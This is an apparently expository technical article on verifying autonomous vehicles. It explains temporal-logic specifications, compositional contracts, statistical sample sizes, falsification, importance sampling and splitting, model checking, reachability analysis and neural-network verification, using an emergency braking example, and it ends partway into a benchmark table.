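# Scaling formal verification and synthesis for autonomous systems with compositional reasoning and contracts

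## The system, the requirement and the ways to check them

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a design meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers routinely use it on integrated circuits, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. It is harder to apply to autonomous systems, which are machines that sense, decide and act in a repeating loop with their environment, without continuous human direction. Self-driving cars and drones, for example, operate in surroundings that nobody can list in advance. Many also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that estimates distance from images. Compositional reasoning is one way to address the difficulty. Engineers analyse each part separately against a written statement of what it needs and what it delivers, then combine the results into a claim about the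 whole machine.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a problem with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. The verifier reports whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If it does not, the verifier usually returns a counterexample, a run in which the system breaks the property. Engineers can write down all three inputs for a device driver. For a car in rush-hour traffic, however, it may be impossible even to name all the variables of the environment, the car's neural network is hard to model, and no one has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian against which to check a pedestrian detector. The paper suggests avoiding the need for such a definition by specifying what the whole vehicle must do, such as keep a minimum distance from any object, and leaving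 the network without a specification of its own.

### The closed loop

In an emergency braking system, perception software estimates the distance to an obstacle from sensor readings of the road ahead. A controller uses that estimate and the car's speed to set the throttle or brake. The car's resulting position and speed determine the next sensor readings, so engineers call this a closed loop.

A small measurement error can grow as it passes through the control loop. Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and runs its loop ten times a second. It needs 10 m to stop, so a controller that brakes when the measured distance is 12 m leaves a gap of 2 m. If the true distance is 12 m but the sensor reads 12.05 m, the controller waits one more cycle. If the car is still accelerating at 2 m/s², it covers another 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s before the brake comes on.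 Stopping then takes 10.4 m, which leaves a gap of 0.59 m. The 5 cm error shrinks the gap by 1.41 m because the car gets closer and speeds up during the extra cycle, and stopping distance rises with the square of speed.

Feedback also corrects errors, because each reading is new, and a controller with a margin in its threshold would have tolerated those 5 cm. Whether errors grow or shrink depends on the particular loop, which is the main reason for analysing a perception component together with the rest of the car. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) give an example from simulation in *VERIFAI*. A car had to steer round a disabled vehicle and some traffic cones, starting its lane change when a neural network estimated that the cones were less than 15 m away. When the disabled vehicle was orange, the network failed to detect the cones in front of it, so the lane change began too late and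 the car crashed. This example shows one crash resulting from a perception failure and does not measure how fast errors grow in general.

### A braking system with three sensors

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe a simplified automatic emergency braking system that packs most of these difficulties into a few parts. Three sensors measure the distance to the car in front:

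- a radar, whose manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide;
- a laser sensor, whose manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when the air is free of rain and snow;
- a camera with a machine-learned distance estimator, which comes with no guarantee.

A median filter outputs the middle of the three readings. A throttle controller is designed to hold a set distance, and a safety filter downstream overrides the throttle with full braking whenever the measured distance falls below a threshold. Under full braking, the vehicle loses a fixed amount of speed at each time step until it stops.

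The median filter smooths out noise and also protects against a single faulty sensor. The middle of three numbers always lies within the range spanned by any two of them, so if the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 m of the truth, the output is too, even when the camera reports 35 m for a car that is 20 m away. Behind a motorcycle in the rain, however, the radar and the laser can both fail. In the model of Vin and colleagues, a failing radar reads too high and a failing laser reads too low, so when both fail the filter outputs the camera's reading, and the car depends on the one sensor whose accuracy is not guaranteed.

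The experiments simulate each sensor by adding an error to the true distance, without running a neural network. For the camera, the error is a little Gaussian noise. The results are therefore evidence about a method of analysis and don't measure how accurate learned perception is.

The same loop exists in hardware, sometimes with its parts connected differently. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a golf cart on which radar finds and tracks obstacles and the camera image confirms them. The cart brakes when the time to collision with a confirmed obstacle is short enough, so a camera that misses a real obstacle can prevent braking. The median filter would override the camera's error if the other two sensors were right.

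### The requirement as a formula

A trace is the record of system and environment states over one run, with one entry per time step. A specification is a requirement precise enough that any trace can be judged to satisfy or violate it. In words, the requirement on the braking system is that the car must never come closer than 2 m to the car in front. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, shortens this to

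*always (distance ≥ 2 m)*, or in symbols **G**(*d* ≥ 2).

The operator *always*, written **G** for "globally", requires the condition in brackets to hold at every step of the trace. A run with distances of 14, 9, 5, 2.6 and 2.3 m satisfies the formula, and one with 14, 9, 4, 1.6 and 1.6 m violates it. Vin and colleagues use the same form with a limit of 5 instead of 2. Other operators express order and deadlines. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) uses *eventually* with a time limit to require that whenever the traffic light is red, the car's speed reaches zero within three seconds.

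Many tools also compute a score, often called robustness, that measures how narrowly a trace passes or fails. For the braking requirement, the score is the smallest value of *d* − 2 over the run, which is 0.3 m for the first trace above and −0.4 m for the second. A search algorithm can use the score to check whether it is getting closer to a violation.

The formula has three limits. First, on a finite trace, *always* means until the recording stops, so a thirty-second run gives no evidence about what happens afterwards. Second, a car that never starts moving also satisfies the formula. Vin and colleagues guard against this kind of empty success in a second example, in which a drone flying along a wall must keep its clearance but also move closer whenever it is far enough away. Third, the formula applies to one trace at a time and doesn't specify how often it must hold across traces. The regulation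 that Vin and colleagues imagine for their braking system would require the car to keep its distance in at least a given percentage of cases, shown with a given confidence.

### Simulators, scenarios and black boxes

Traces of rare and dangerous events come mostly from simulators. At each time step, a simulator uses the state of the road and the car's commands to compute the next state. An engineer can simulate ten thousand near-collisions without damaging a car, but these runs don't show whether the simulated road matches the real one.

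Scenic is a programming language for describing what a simulator should simulate. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, which are arrangements of cars, people and objects. In an example from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a program for bumper-to-bumper traffic can set a distribution for the distance between cars and let the location vary over every three-lane road in a city. For scenes that change over time, the program also generates a policy that determines how the other road users act at each step, according to *Scenic* (2020). The language connects to several driving simulators, including CARLA and MetaDrive. *ScenicRules* (2026) uses the language to turn ranges for quantities such as target speed and braking force into a driving benchmark.

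When a claim states a probability, the distribution it assumes is part of the claim. If the program makes rain less frequent, the braking system will probably score better, even though the car hasn't changed.

VerifAI, a toolkit by Dreossi and colleagues, adds a search over meaningful features of a scene, such as the positions and colours of cars, while the simulator produces the pixels. It picks a scene, runs it in the simulator and scores the resulting trace against the specification. Some search methods use the score to pick the next scene. The search can turn one real event into many tests. Dreossi and colleagues rebuilt a 2017 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which stopped traffic hid a turning car from an autonomous one, then varied the starting positions to see how early a warning from the intersection would have to arrive.

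All of these tools treat the neural network as a black box. They run it and observe its outputs without reasoning about its internals. An engineer can read every weight, but Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry report in a later revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that the networks they used for emergency braking had up to 60 million parameters. No single parameter corresponds to anything like "cone" or "20 metres". Checking every input is also infeasible, since Păsăreanu and colleagues count 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels. The black-box approach works for any network, including a retrained version, but only the runs someone has actually made count as evidence.

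### Four kinds of analysis

Engineers have four broad ways to connect a system with its specification.

| Analysis | Takes in | Returns | What the answer entitles one to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | A system that runs in a simulator, a range of scenes, a specification | A violating trace, or none within the budget | With a trace: this simulated system can fail, and here is how. Without one: this search found no failure |
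| Statistical verification | The same, plus a probability distribution over scenes and a confidence level | A lower bound on the probability that the specification holds | Under this distribution, the system meets the specification with at least this probability, at this confidence |
| Exhaustive verification | A mathematical model of system and environment, a specification | A proof, a counterexample, or no answer | With a proof: every trace that the model allows satisfies the specification |
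| Synthesis | A model of the environment and the physical dynamics, a specification | A controller, or a finding that none exists | The controller meets the specification in every environment that the model allows |

Falsification and statistical verification can use the same simulator but choose runs differently. A falsifier searches for runs in which the system fails. Dreossi and colleagues ran one for 1,000 iterations on a trained controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and the controller failed in 38 of them. Those 38 cases can help engineers repair the controller, but 3.8% is not its failure rate, because the training reward guided the choice of cases.

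A search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none. If one scene in 10,000 leads to a collision, a thousand random draws will miss all such scenes about nine times out of ten. A guided search can do worse if its score leads it into the wrong region. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore object to falsification as a basis for certification. They find it very useful for debugging, but think it is unclear how it could provide a guarantee.

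Statistical verification draws its scenes independently from the stated distribution instead of searching for failures, so even a test campaign with no failures can put an upper bound on the probability of failure. Vin and colleagues flew their simulated drone 1,752 times in eight hours without a violation. They could conclude with 99.9% confidence that the probability of success was at least 99.61%, which still allows about four failures in a thousand flights. Confidence here is the proportion of repeated test campaigns in which the stated bound would be correct.

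Only exhaustive verification can support a claim about every behavior, and that claim covers only the model. If the model assumes that full braking always reduces speed by the same amount, the proof does not apply to an icy road. A model can also be too cautious. An environment model that allows more behavior than occurs in real traffic is sound for proofs, but Seshia and colleagues expect that for urban driving it would produce so many spurious counterexamples that verification would be useless in practice.

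Synthesis also depends on the model, and it depends even more on the specification, because nothing else determines the result. If the specification is only *always (distance ≥ 2 m)* and the car starts at a safe distance from parked traffic, a synthesis tool could correctly return a controller that never releases the brake.

### Contracts, informally

All four analyses can treat the machine as a whole, which engineers call monolithic analysis. Alternatively, each component can be given a contract, a pair (*A*, *G*) under which the component guarantees *G* whenever its assumption *A* holds. For the radar, *A* is that the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and *G* is that the reading lies within 0.1 m of the true distance. If the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle, *A* is false, so the radar cannot violate the contract whatever it reports.

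Contracts come from software and hardware verification, where a procedure's contract states what is assumed about its starting state and what is guaranteed about its final state. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggested that designers of AI systems could likewise combine guarantees about components to establish properties of the whole system.

The safety argument for the braking system combines three claims. Perception measures distance to within 0.1 m. The controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is below the danger threshold plus 0.1 m, a margin its designers added to cover the sensing error. Under full braking, the vehicle slows at a known rate. Together these claims should imply that the car keeps its distance, and that implication must also be proved. Splitting the argument this way lets each claim have its own kind of evidence: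 a proof for the safety filter (a few lines of code), braking tests for the vehicle, and simulation for the perception system in conditions where the manufacturers guarantee nothing. When the camera's network changes, the proof about the safety filter remains valid.

In a closed loop, the components depend on each other. The camera's position depends on what the controller did a moment ago, and the controller relies on the camera. Proving each component correct on the assumption that the other is correct does not yet prove that either one is. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that sound rules for such circular reasoning rest on induction, for instance over time. If everything has held up to the current step, the components' guarantees ensure that it also holds at the next.

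Another problem is that some components cannot be formally specified. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry advised leaving the network without a formal specification. In a later revision, they call compositional reasoning essential for large systems but concede that it needs components that can be specified, and they write that a theory of contracts for AI-based systems did not yet exist. Vin and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the contract for perception in terms of distance in metres, which a simulator can check, so they don't have to define what a car looks like. The contract applies only when there is a car ahead, so a perception system that reports an obstacle on an empty road, and makes the car brake unnecessarily, still satisfies it.

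## What a whole-system simulation campaign costs

Writing contracts takes effort, and the effort pays only where analysing the machine as a whole is expensive. For simulation, a rough estimate of the expense is

cost = number of runs × length of each run × number of separate searches.

The number of runs depends on how strong a claim the engineers want to make, and the length of each run depends on how long the system must operate before it meets the situations that matter. Requirements that cannot share simulations need separate searches. Software changes also call for new runs, so a team that revises its controller twenty times may have to run the whole campaign twenty times.

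### How many runs

Suppose engineers want to claim that a braking system keeps its distance in at least 99.9% of runs, with scenes drawn at random from a stated distribution. They simulate *n* independent runs and see no violation. If the true probability of success were *p*, a clean record would occur with probability *p*ⁿ. The engineers choose *n* so that *p*ⁿ is at most 1 − *c*. A system that falls short of the target then passes the test in at most a fraction 1 − *c* of campaigns, and a pass supports the claim with confidence *c*. Solving for *n* gives

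*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(*p*).

Demonstrating 99.9% success at 99% confidence takes 4,603 runs, rounded up. The times below assume one machine that simulates in real time.

| Success probability to show | Confidence | Failure-free runs | At 30 seconds each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 459 | 4 hours | 77 hours |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 25 hours | 499 hours |
| 99.9% | 99% | 4,603 | 38 hours | 767 hours |
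| 99.9% | 99.9% | 6,905 | 58 hours | 1,151 hours |
| 99.99% | 99% | 46,050 | 384 hours | 7,675 hours |

Extra confidence is fairly cheap, but each tenfold cut in the permitted failure rate costs ten times as many runs.

The formula assumes that no run fails. If one of the 4,603 runs violates the requirement, the engineers can claim only about 99.86%. To allow one violation and still claim 99.9%, they need about 6,640 runs. This allowance is useful even for good systems. A car that fails once in 10,000 runs is ten times better than the target, but it would still fail at least once in 37% of 4,603-run campaigns.

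When some runs fail, the calculation uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact method for proportions. Given *k* failures in *n* runs, the bound is the highest failure probability at which *k* or fewer failures would occur with probability at least 1 − *c*. When *k* is zero, it reduces to the formula above.

Engineers who want to estimate the success probability, and not merely show that it exceeds a target, can use Hoeffding's inequality. To get within ε of the true value with confidence 1 − δ, it requires

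*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Using Hoeffding's bound, estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, whatever the true probability is. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that Clopper-Pearson intervals achieve the same precision with at most 9,701 runs, and they advise against using Hoeffding's bound for probabilities. An error of 0.01 is too large to distinguish a 99.9% system from a 99% one. Reducing the error to 0.001 increases the number of runs under Hoeffding's bound to about 1.84 million, because the number grows with the inverse square of the error.

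*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the failure-free formula to miles on real roads. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence and that developers needed other methods.

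Simulation is faster than road testing, but its bounds apply only to the simulated car, and running more simulations would not narrow the gap between simulated and real results. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* repeated selected simulated cases on a test track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, but only 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track.

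### What long runs add

In the table, a campaign of ten-minute runs takes twenty times as long as one of 30-second runs because the target stays at 99.9% per run, which is much stricter for longer runs. If the failure rate is constant over time, a car that succeeds in 99.9% of ten-minute runs must succeed in 99.995% of 30-second stretches. If the engineers instead keep the target at 99.9% per 30 seconds, a ten-minute run needs to succeed only 98.0% of the time, and 231 runs without a failure are enough to show it. Those runs take 38.5 hours in total, almost the same as the 4,603 short ones. At a constant failure rate, longer runs therefore do not in themselves require more total simulation.

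But failures in traffic tend to cluster around particular events. In *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023) simulated one car following another to an intersection, where the leader turned left, turned right or went straight with equal probability. The follower had to stay between 5 and 15 m behind, judging the distance from camera images. An obstacle in one of nine colours stood past the intersection, and only a black one could confuse the follower's image processing.

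Simulating this scenario as a whole took 639 runs averaging 1,796 simulator steps each, or about six hours on a quad-core processor, and gave an estimated success probability of 88%. The approach to the intersection accounts for about 1,100 steps of each run. When Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia (2024) simulated that stretch separately in *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, they saw no violation in 76 runs. Around 60% of the computing therefore went into repeating an uneventful stretch to reach the part where failures occur. They identify this repetition as the waste that their stage-by-stage method avoids, and the method used about a quarter as many steps in this example.

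Branching reduces how often the campaign tests each case. If the nine colours are equally likely, a left turn followed by a black obstacle comes up once in 27 runs, or about 24 times in the campaign. With ten such intersections in a row, any given route would come up once in 59,049 runs, and each additional obstacle multiplies the combinations of colour and position.

The number of random runs *n* needed to bound the overall failure probability does not depend on the number of combinations. But the bound applies to the average over all combinations, so the car could still crash nearly every time on a rare route. Supporting a claim about that route requires enough runs that reach it. A falsifier looking for a bad combination also has more to search as the number of combinations grows.

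Buying more computers lets a campaign do more runs at once, but it usually doesn't shorten a single run. Each simulation step starts from the state that the previous step produced, so one machine usually has to work through a ten-minute run from beginning to end.

### Many requirements

A vehicle has many requirements besides keeping its distance. Simulating a trace usually takes most of the computing time, and checking the recorded trace against another requirement adds little. If engineers want to claim 99.9% success for each of 100 requirements, with 99% confidence that all 100 claims are correct, they can divide the 1% allowance for error equally, giving each claim 0.01%. The chance that any claim is wrong is then at most 1%, even if the requirements tend to fail together. The formula gives 9,206 runs, twice the number for a single requirement.

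If no run violates any requirement, even the doubling is unnecessary. The engineers can treat "all 100 requirements hold" as one requirement from the start, and 4,603 clean runs show that it holds at least 99.9% of the time. Separate claims are useful when some requirements fail, because the others keep their bounds.

Requirements that apply only occasionally need far more simulation runs. Suppose a car must pull over when an ambulance approaches, which happens in 1% of runs. A campaign of 4,603 runs with no failures would include about 46 ambulances, which is only enough to show that the car pulls over at least about 90% of the time. Showing 99.9% takes about 460,000 runs, or 160 days at 30 seconds each. Engineers can avoid most of these runs by writing a scenario in which an ambulance always appears, but they then need a separate campaign for each such condition, and each result applies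 only to runs in which that condition occurs.

Falsification may also need a separate search for each requirement, since its score usually covers only one. Scenes that bring a car close to a cyclist may not test whether it stops at red lights. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) extended the VerifAI toolkit to look for violations of several requirements in one search. The user supplies a "rulebook", a graph showing which requirements take priority over others. The search divides the range of each scene feature into intervals and favours those that have produced the worst violations under the rulebook, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

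The method was tested on a car that had to stay at least 5 m from each of five others at an intersection. With a priority order, a search on one simulator found scenes that violated four of the five requirements at once, and a search on five parallel simulators found scenes that violated all five. Without priorities, the counts were three and four. An older search method found nothing when its only goal was to violate all five at once, perhaps because violating four did not count toward that goal.

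This comparison changes both the search method and the goal, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Five copies of one distance requirement are also an easier test than a realistic mix of rules about distance, signals and lanes.

### Making whole-system runs go further

The simplest remedy is to simulate in parallel. Viswanadha and colleagues ran seven traffic scenarios in the CARLA simulator for 30 minutes each. Five parallel processes completed 2.73 to 5.04 times as many simulations as one process. The confidence interval for the probability of an unsafe scene shrank to between 0.44 and 0.61 of its former width, roughly as expected, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. Parallel machines shorten the wait without reducing the computation. A hundred of them could finish 4,603 ten-minute runs in about eight hours, but the runs would still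 use 767 machine-hours.

Engineers can reduce the number of runs with importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for it. If rain falls in 1% of the original scenes and in half of the simulated ones, each failure in the rain counts as 0.02 failures and each failure in the dry as 1.98. The weighted average is still a correct estimate of the original failure probability, but the Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply because the weighted outcomes are no longer plain successes and failures.

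Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a replacement that holds for a finite number of runs. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

*Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/β) / *N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β) / (3(*N* − 1)),

where *Z* is the weighted average of the failures, *V* is their sample variance, *N* is the number of runs and *W* is the largest weight that any run can have. To keep *W* small, they draw some scenes from the original distribution and the rest from a region where earlier simulations suggested that failures were likely.

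One test of the method used a cruise-control model in which a following car must brake to avoid the car ahead. A supposedly safe set of starting conditions was computed for brakes that slow the car at 8 m/s², but the simulations used weaker brakes of 3 m/s². The gap between the method's bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of simulation runs. With ordinary sampling it shrank at close to 1/√*N*, so halving the gap took about four times as many runs, compared with about twice as many for the method.

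Importance sampling loses its advantage when the aim is to certify a system that never fails in testing. Suppose half the scenes come from the dangerous region, so that *W* is 2. Even with no failures, the last term of the bound requires about 24,700 runs to show a failure probability below 0.1% at 99% confidence, while ordinary sampling needs 4,603. With this bound, importance sampling is better suited to estimating a failure probability that is known to be above zero. The experiment also used simple point-mass cars, and finding the dangerous region in a full driving simulator could itself take many runs.

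Importance splitting keeps the original probability distribution and restarts runs that come close to a failure. Suppose one run in ten brings the car within 10 m of an obstacle. The simulator saves its state at that moment, and engineers launch new runs from the saved states. If one in ten of these comes within 5 m, and one in ten of the next batch within 2 m, the estimated probability of violating the 2 m limit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. With three batches of 1,000 runs, about 100 runs in the last batch violate the limit, whereas 3,000 ordinary runs would produce about three violations. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control (2026)* uses this scheme to study failures in networks. The saved state must include everything the simulator needs to resume, which for a vehicle would include the internal state of its software. The restarted runs must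 also contain some randomness, or those launched from the same state would be identical.

Splitting works well only if the intermediate levels lead towards the failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting (2026)* reports that its efficiency depends strongly on where the levels are placed. Levels based on distance would work poorly if the danger came from a pedestrian stepping out at a particular moment, because the run would look harmless until then. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting (2025)* found that earlier automatic methods for choosing levels were ineffective when a failure is rare because of its timing, and proposed a method that takes the model's timers into account. These results are for formal models with random timers, and the gain for a driving simulator has yet to be measured.

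Adaptive stress testing looks for plausible failures without estimating how often they occur. A reinforcement-learning program adds an error to the vehicle's perception at every step. It is rewarded more for errors that the sensors are likely to make and penalized if the run ends without a collision. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in on the highway. The study treated the planner as a black box and disturbed only the perceived position of the other vehicle.

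In 2,000 ordinary runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never collided. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 test runs. Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based sampling, which trains a generative model on the error sequences that bring the vehicles closest together. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Including training, stress testing took about 14.5 hours and diffusion-based sampling about 17. The stress-testing time excludes a preliminary comparison of 15 settings at 300 runs each, in which two of the four learning rates produced collisions only 3% of the time.

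The collisions from stress testing tended to follow a single pattern and depended on improbable errors. Diffusion-based sampling found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and far more probable. Warner and colleagues judged that the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine collisions, and attributed the other five to the planner.

These percentages are not failure rates, and they don't contradict the 2,000 clean runs. Those runs show with 99% confidence that the truck succeeds at least 99.77% of the time under the assumed sensor errors, so it could still collide in about two runs per thousand. The guided searches took about a day of computing to find failures for the engineers to repair. To claim a 99.9% success rate for the repaired planner, the engineers would still need several thousand runs drawn from the original distribution.

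### When to stop

The sample sizes above apply only if engineers choose the number of runs in advance. Stopping when the estimate settles down can end a campaign too early. For example, the width of the usual textbook interval for a proportion depends on the observed mix of successes and failures, so it is zero as long as every run has succeeded. Engineers who check after ten runs and stop if the interval is narrow enough would treat ten successes as conclusive. But a system that works only 90% of the time produces ten successes in a row 35% of the time.

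Switching to Clopper-Pearson intervals does not fix this. Budde and colleagues explain that checking after every run is unsound in general because the estimate and the width of its interval are correlated. A lucky streak can both push the estimate too high and narrow the interval, so the campaign is more likely to stop when the estimate is wrong. In their experiments on 44 benchmark problems, a procedure of this kind with a nominal confidence of 95% was right 93.7% of the time on average and 72% of the time in the worst case. Those problems involved average costs and rewards, but the same flaw affects estimates of success probabilities. Of ten tools that let users request a given precision for a probability, only two used a sound method by default.

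Yalcinkaya and colleagues ended their six-hour driving campaign when the standard error of the cars' final positions and orientations was changing by less than a set threshold. This rule ignores violations, and standard error falls as runs accumulate whether or not the system is safe. The 639 runs were enough to estimate a success probability near 88% to within a few percentage points. But a campaign of that size has a more than 50% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

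Waiting for 4,603 clean runs in a row is no better, because even a poor system will eventually produce such a streak. Budde and colleagues describe a sound way to save runs in two steps. Engineers first use part of the error allowance to make a rough estimate of the success probability, then use that estimate to fix the number of runs for the rest of the campaign. A probability close to 0 or 1 needs fewer runs than one near a half, so the first step can save at least as many runs as it uses.

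## Where exhaustive verification stops

The computation needed for exhaustive verification depends on the size of the model rather than on the number of runs, and that size can grow exponentially with the number of components, physical variables or neural-network units. Researchers have found ways to avoid much of this growth, so a simple count of states or cases often makes a problem look harder than it is.

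### Joint states

A model checker is a program that explores every state a finite model can reach. It starts from the initial states and works out every possible next state until it finds a violation or no new states remain. Each state of the whole system lists the state of every component, so the number of possible joint states is the product of the components' state counts. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. Ten components with 100 states each have up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint states, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. The number the checker visits can be smaller, because components constrain each other and the system cannot reach some combinations.

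Symbolic model checking stores a set of states as a formula instead of a list. For a system of ten components, the formula "every component is in one of its first 50 states" consists of ten short conditions and covers about 10¹⁷ joint states. A common format is the binary decision diagram, a graph of yes/no questions about the bits of the state, in which identical parts are stored only once. The checker can compute the successors of a whole set in one operation.

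The size of a binary decision diagram depends on the order in which it tests the variables. Testing whether two 32-bit numbers are equal takes 98 nodes if their bits alternate, and about 13 billion if all the bits of one number come first. For multiplication, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of bits in every order. This is a problem for verifying vehicles, because stopping distance depends on the square of speed.

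Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement leaves out most of the detail and restores only what the proof needs:

1. Build a coarse model that allows everything the detailed model can do, and possibly more.
2. Check the coarse model. If it never violates the safety requirement, neither does the detailed one.
3. If the checker finds a counterexample, replay it on the detailed model. If it works there too, the system has a real fault.
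4. If the replay fails, add a distinction to the coarse model that rules out this counterexample, and check again.

Suppose a car travels at no more than 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² from 12 m away, and must stay 2 m from a parked vehicle. A coarse model that records only distance would allow the car to brake at 12 m and still hit the vehicle. The replay fails because the real car stops within 10 m. The missing distinction is whether the car can still stop in time, which is the inequality

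speed² ≤ 10 × (distance − 2).

The inequality holds when braking starts. Under full braking both sides fall at the same rate, so it keeps holding until the car stops. It can hold only if the distance is at least 2 m. Verification therefore needs one yes/no check instead of a table of all speeds and distances.

Abstraction refinement depends on automatically finding yes-or-no questions that separate the system's states, and it may never finish if the detailed model has infinitely many states. The number of abstract states can also double with each question, so 20 questions give up to a million states and 60 give up to about 10¹⁸. The method therefore still can't verify systems whose safety depends on the details of many components at once. The number of states grows the same way in synthesis, which must also choose a response in each one.

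### Grids and sets

Distance and speed vary continuously, so a model checker cannot list their values. Grid-based reachability divides each variable's range into intervals, which together form a grid of cells, and works backwards from collisions to find every cell that could lead to one. Six variables with 100 intervals each give 10¹² cells. Storing one 8-byte number per cell takes 8 terabytes. At a billion cells per second, updating the grid for one time step takes 17 minutes, and 500 steps take nearly six days. A seventh variable with 100 intervals would multiply the storage and computing time by 100.

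The ARCH competition, which compares tools for verifying closed-loop systems, has a category for systems with neural-network controllers. Even its simple cruise-control problem has six variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each of two cars. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the follower, whose controller has five layers of 20 neurons, must keep a safe distance for five seconds. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, list proofs from all four competing tools, with run times between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

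These tools avoid the grid by using set-based reachability. They enclose all the starting states in one geometric shape, then compute a new shape that contains every state the system could reach a moment later. A box in six dimensions takes only 12 numbers to describe. The tools also use more flexible shapes, such as polynomials with an error margin. If none of the computed shapes touches a collision state, the system is safe whichever starting state it begins in.

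They cover a smaller set of starting states than the grid, which covers all of them. In the cruise-control problem, each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 m/s. Covering all pairs of speeds between 0 and 40 m/s with boxes of that size would take 40,000 analyses, even without varying the initial accelerations.

A drone problem with 12 variables shows how much the precision of the shapes matters. The drone can start anywhere within 0.4 units of zero in each of six variables. The tool CORA verified this whole starting box in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the box into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach verified only a box a hundredth as wide in each variable, and it would take 100⁶, or 10¹², such boxes to fill the original one.

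Engineers can also simplify the dynamics before the analysis starts. The cruise controller and its requirement depend on the gap between the cars, not on their positions. Replacing the two positions with the gap leaves five variables and reduces the grid from 10¹² cells to 10¹⁰. If a six-variable system separates into two independent groups of three, two grids of a million cells are enough. When the groups influence each other, engineers can treat the influence as an unknown disturbance within fixed limits. This is sound, but it can produce spurious counterexamples. Tightly coupled systems with a dozen variables and a wide range of starting states are still too large for any grid.

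### Case splits in neural networks

Many neural networks consist largely of ReLU units. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once the sign of every sum is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. Each sum whose sign is not fixed doubles the number of cases to check. The networks of ACAS Xu, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

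Sasaki and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, for every network.

Bound propagation often avoids the split. Suppose *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1. A unit that computes *x* − *y* + 3 has a sum between 2 and 4, so it is always on. A unit that computes *x* − *y* has a sum between −1 and 1 and could be on or off. The verifier encloses this unit's output between two straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 to 1 over that range, so it allows an output of 0.5 when the sum is 0, although the true output is 0.

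The verifier carries these bounds through the network, and if the final bounds satisfy the property, the property is proved. Otherwise, it uses branch and bound, which splits one unit into an "on" case and an "off" case and computes tighter bounds for both, since the unit is exactly linear in each case. If the bounds already show whether each unit is on or off for all but 20 of 300 units, at most about a million cases remain, and the verifier can drop a branch as soon as its bounds prove the property.

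VNN-COMP is an annual competition for such verifiers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (93.8%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses bound propagation without branching, proved 544 properties.

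| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per problem | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
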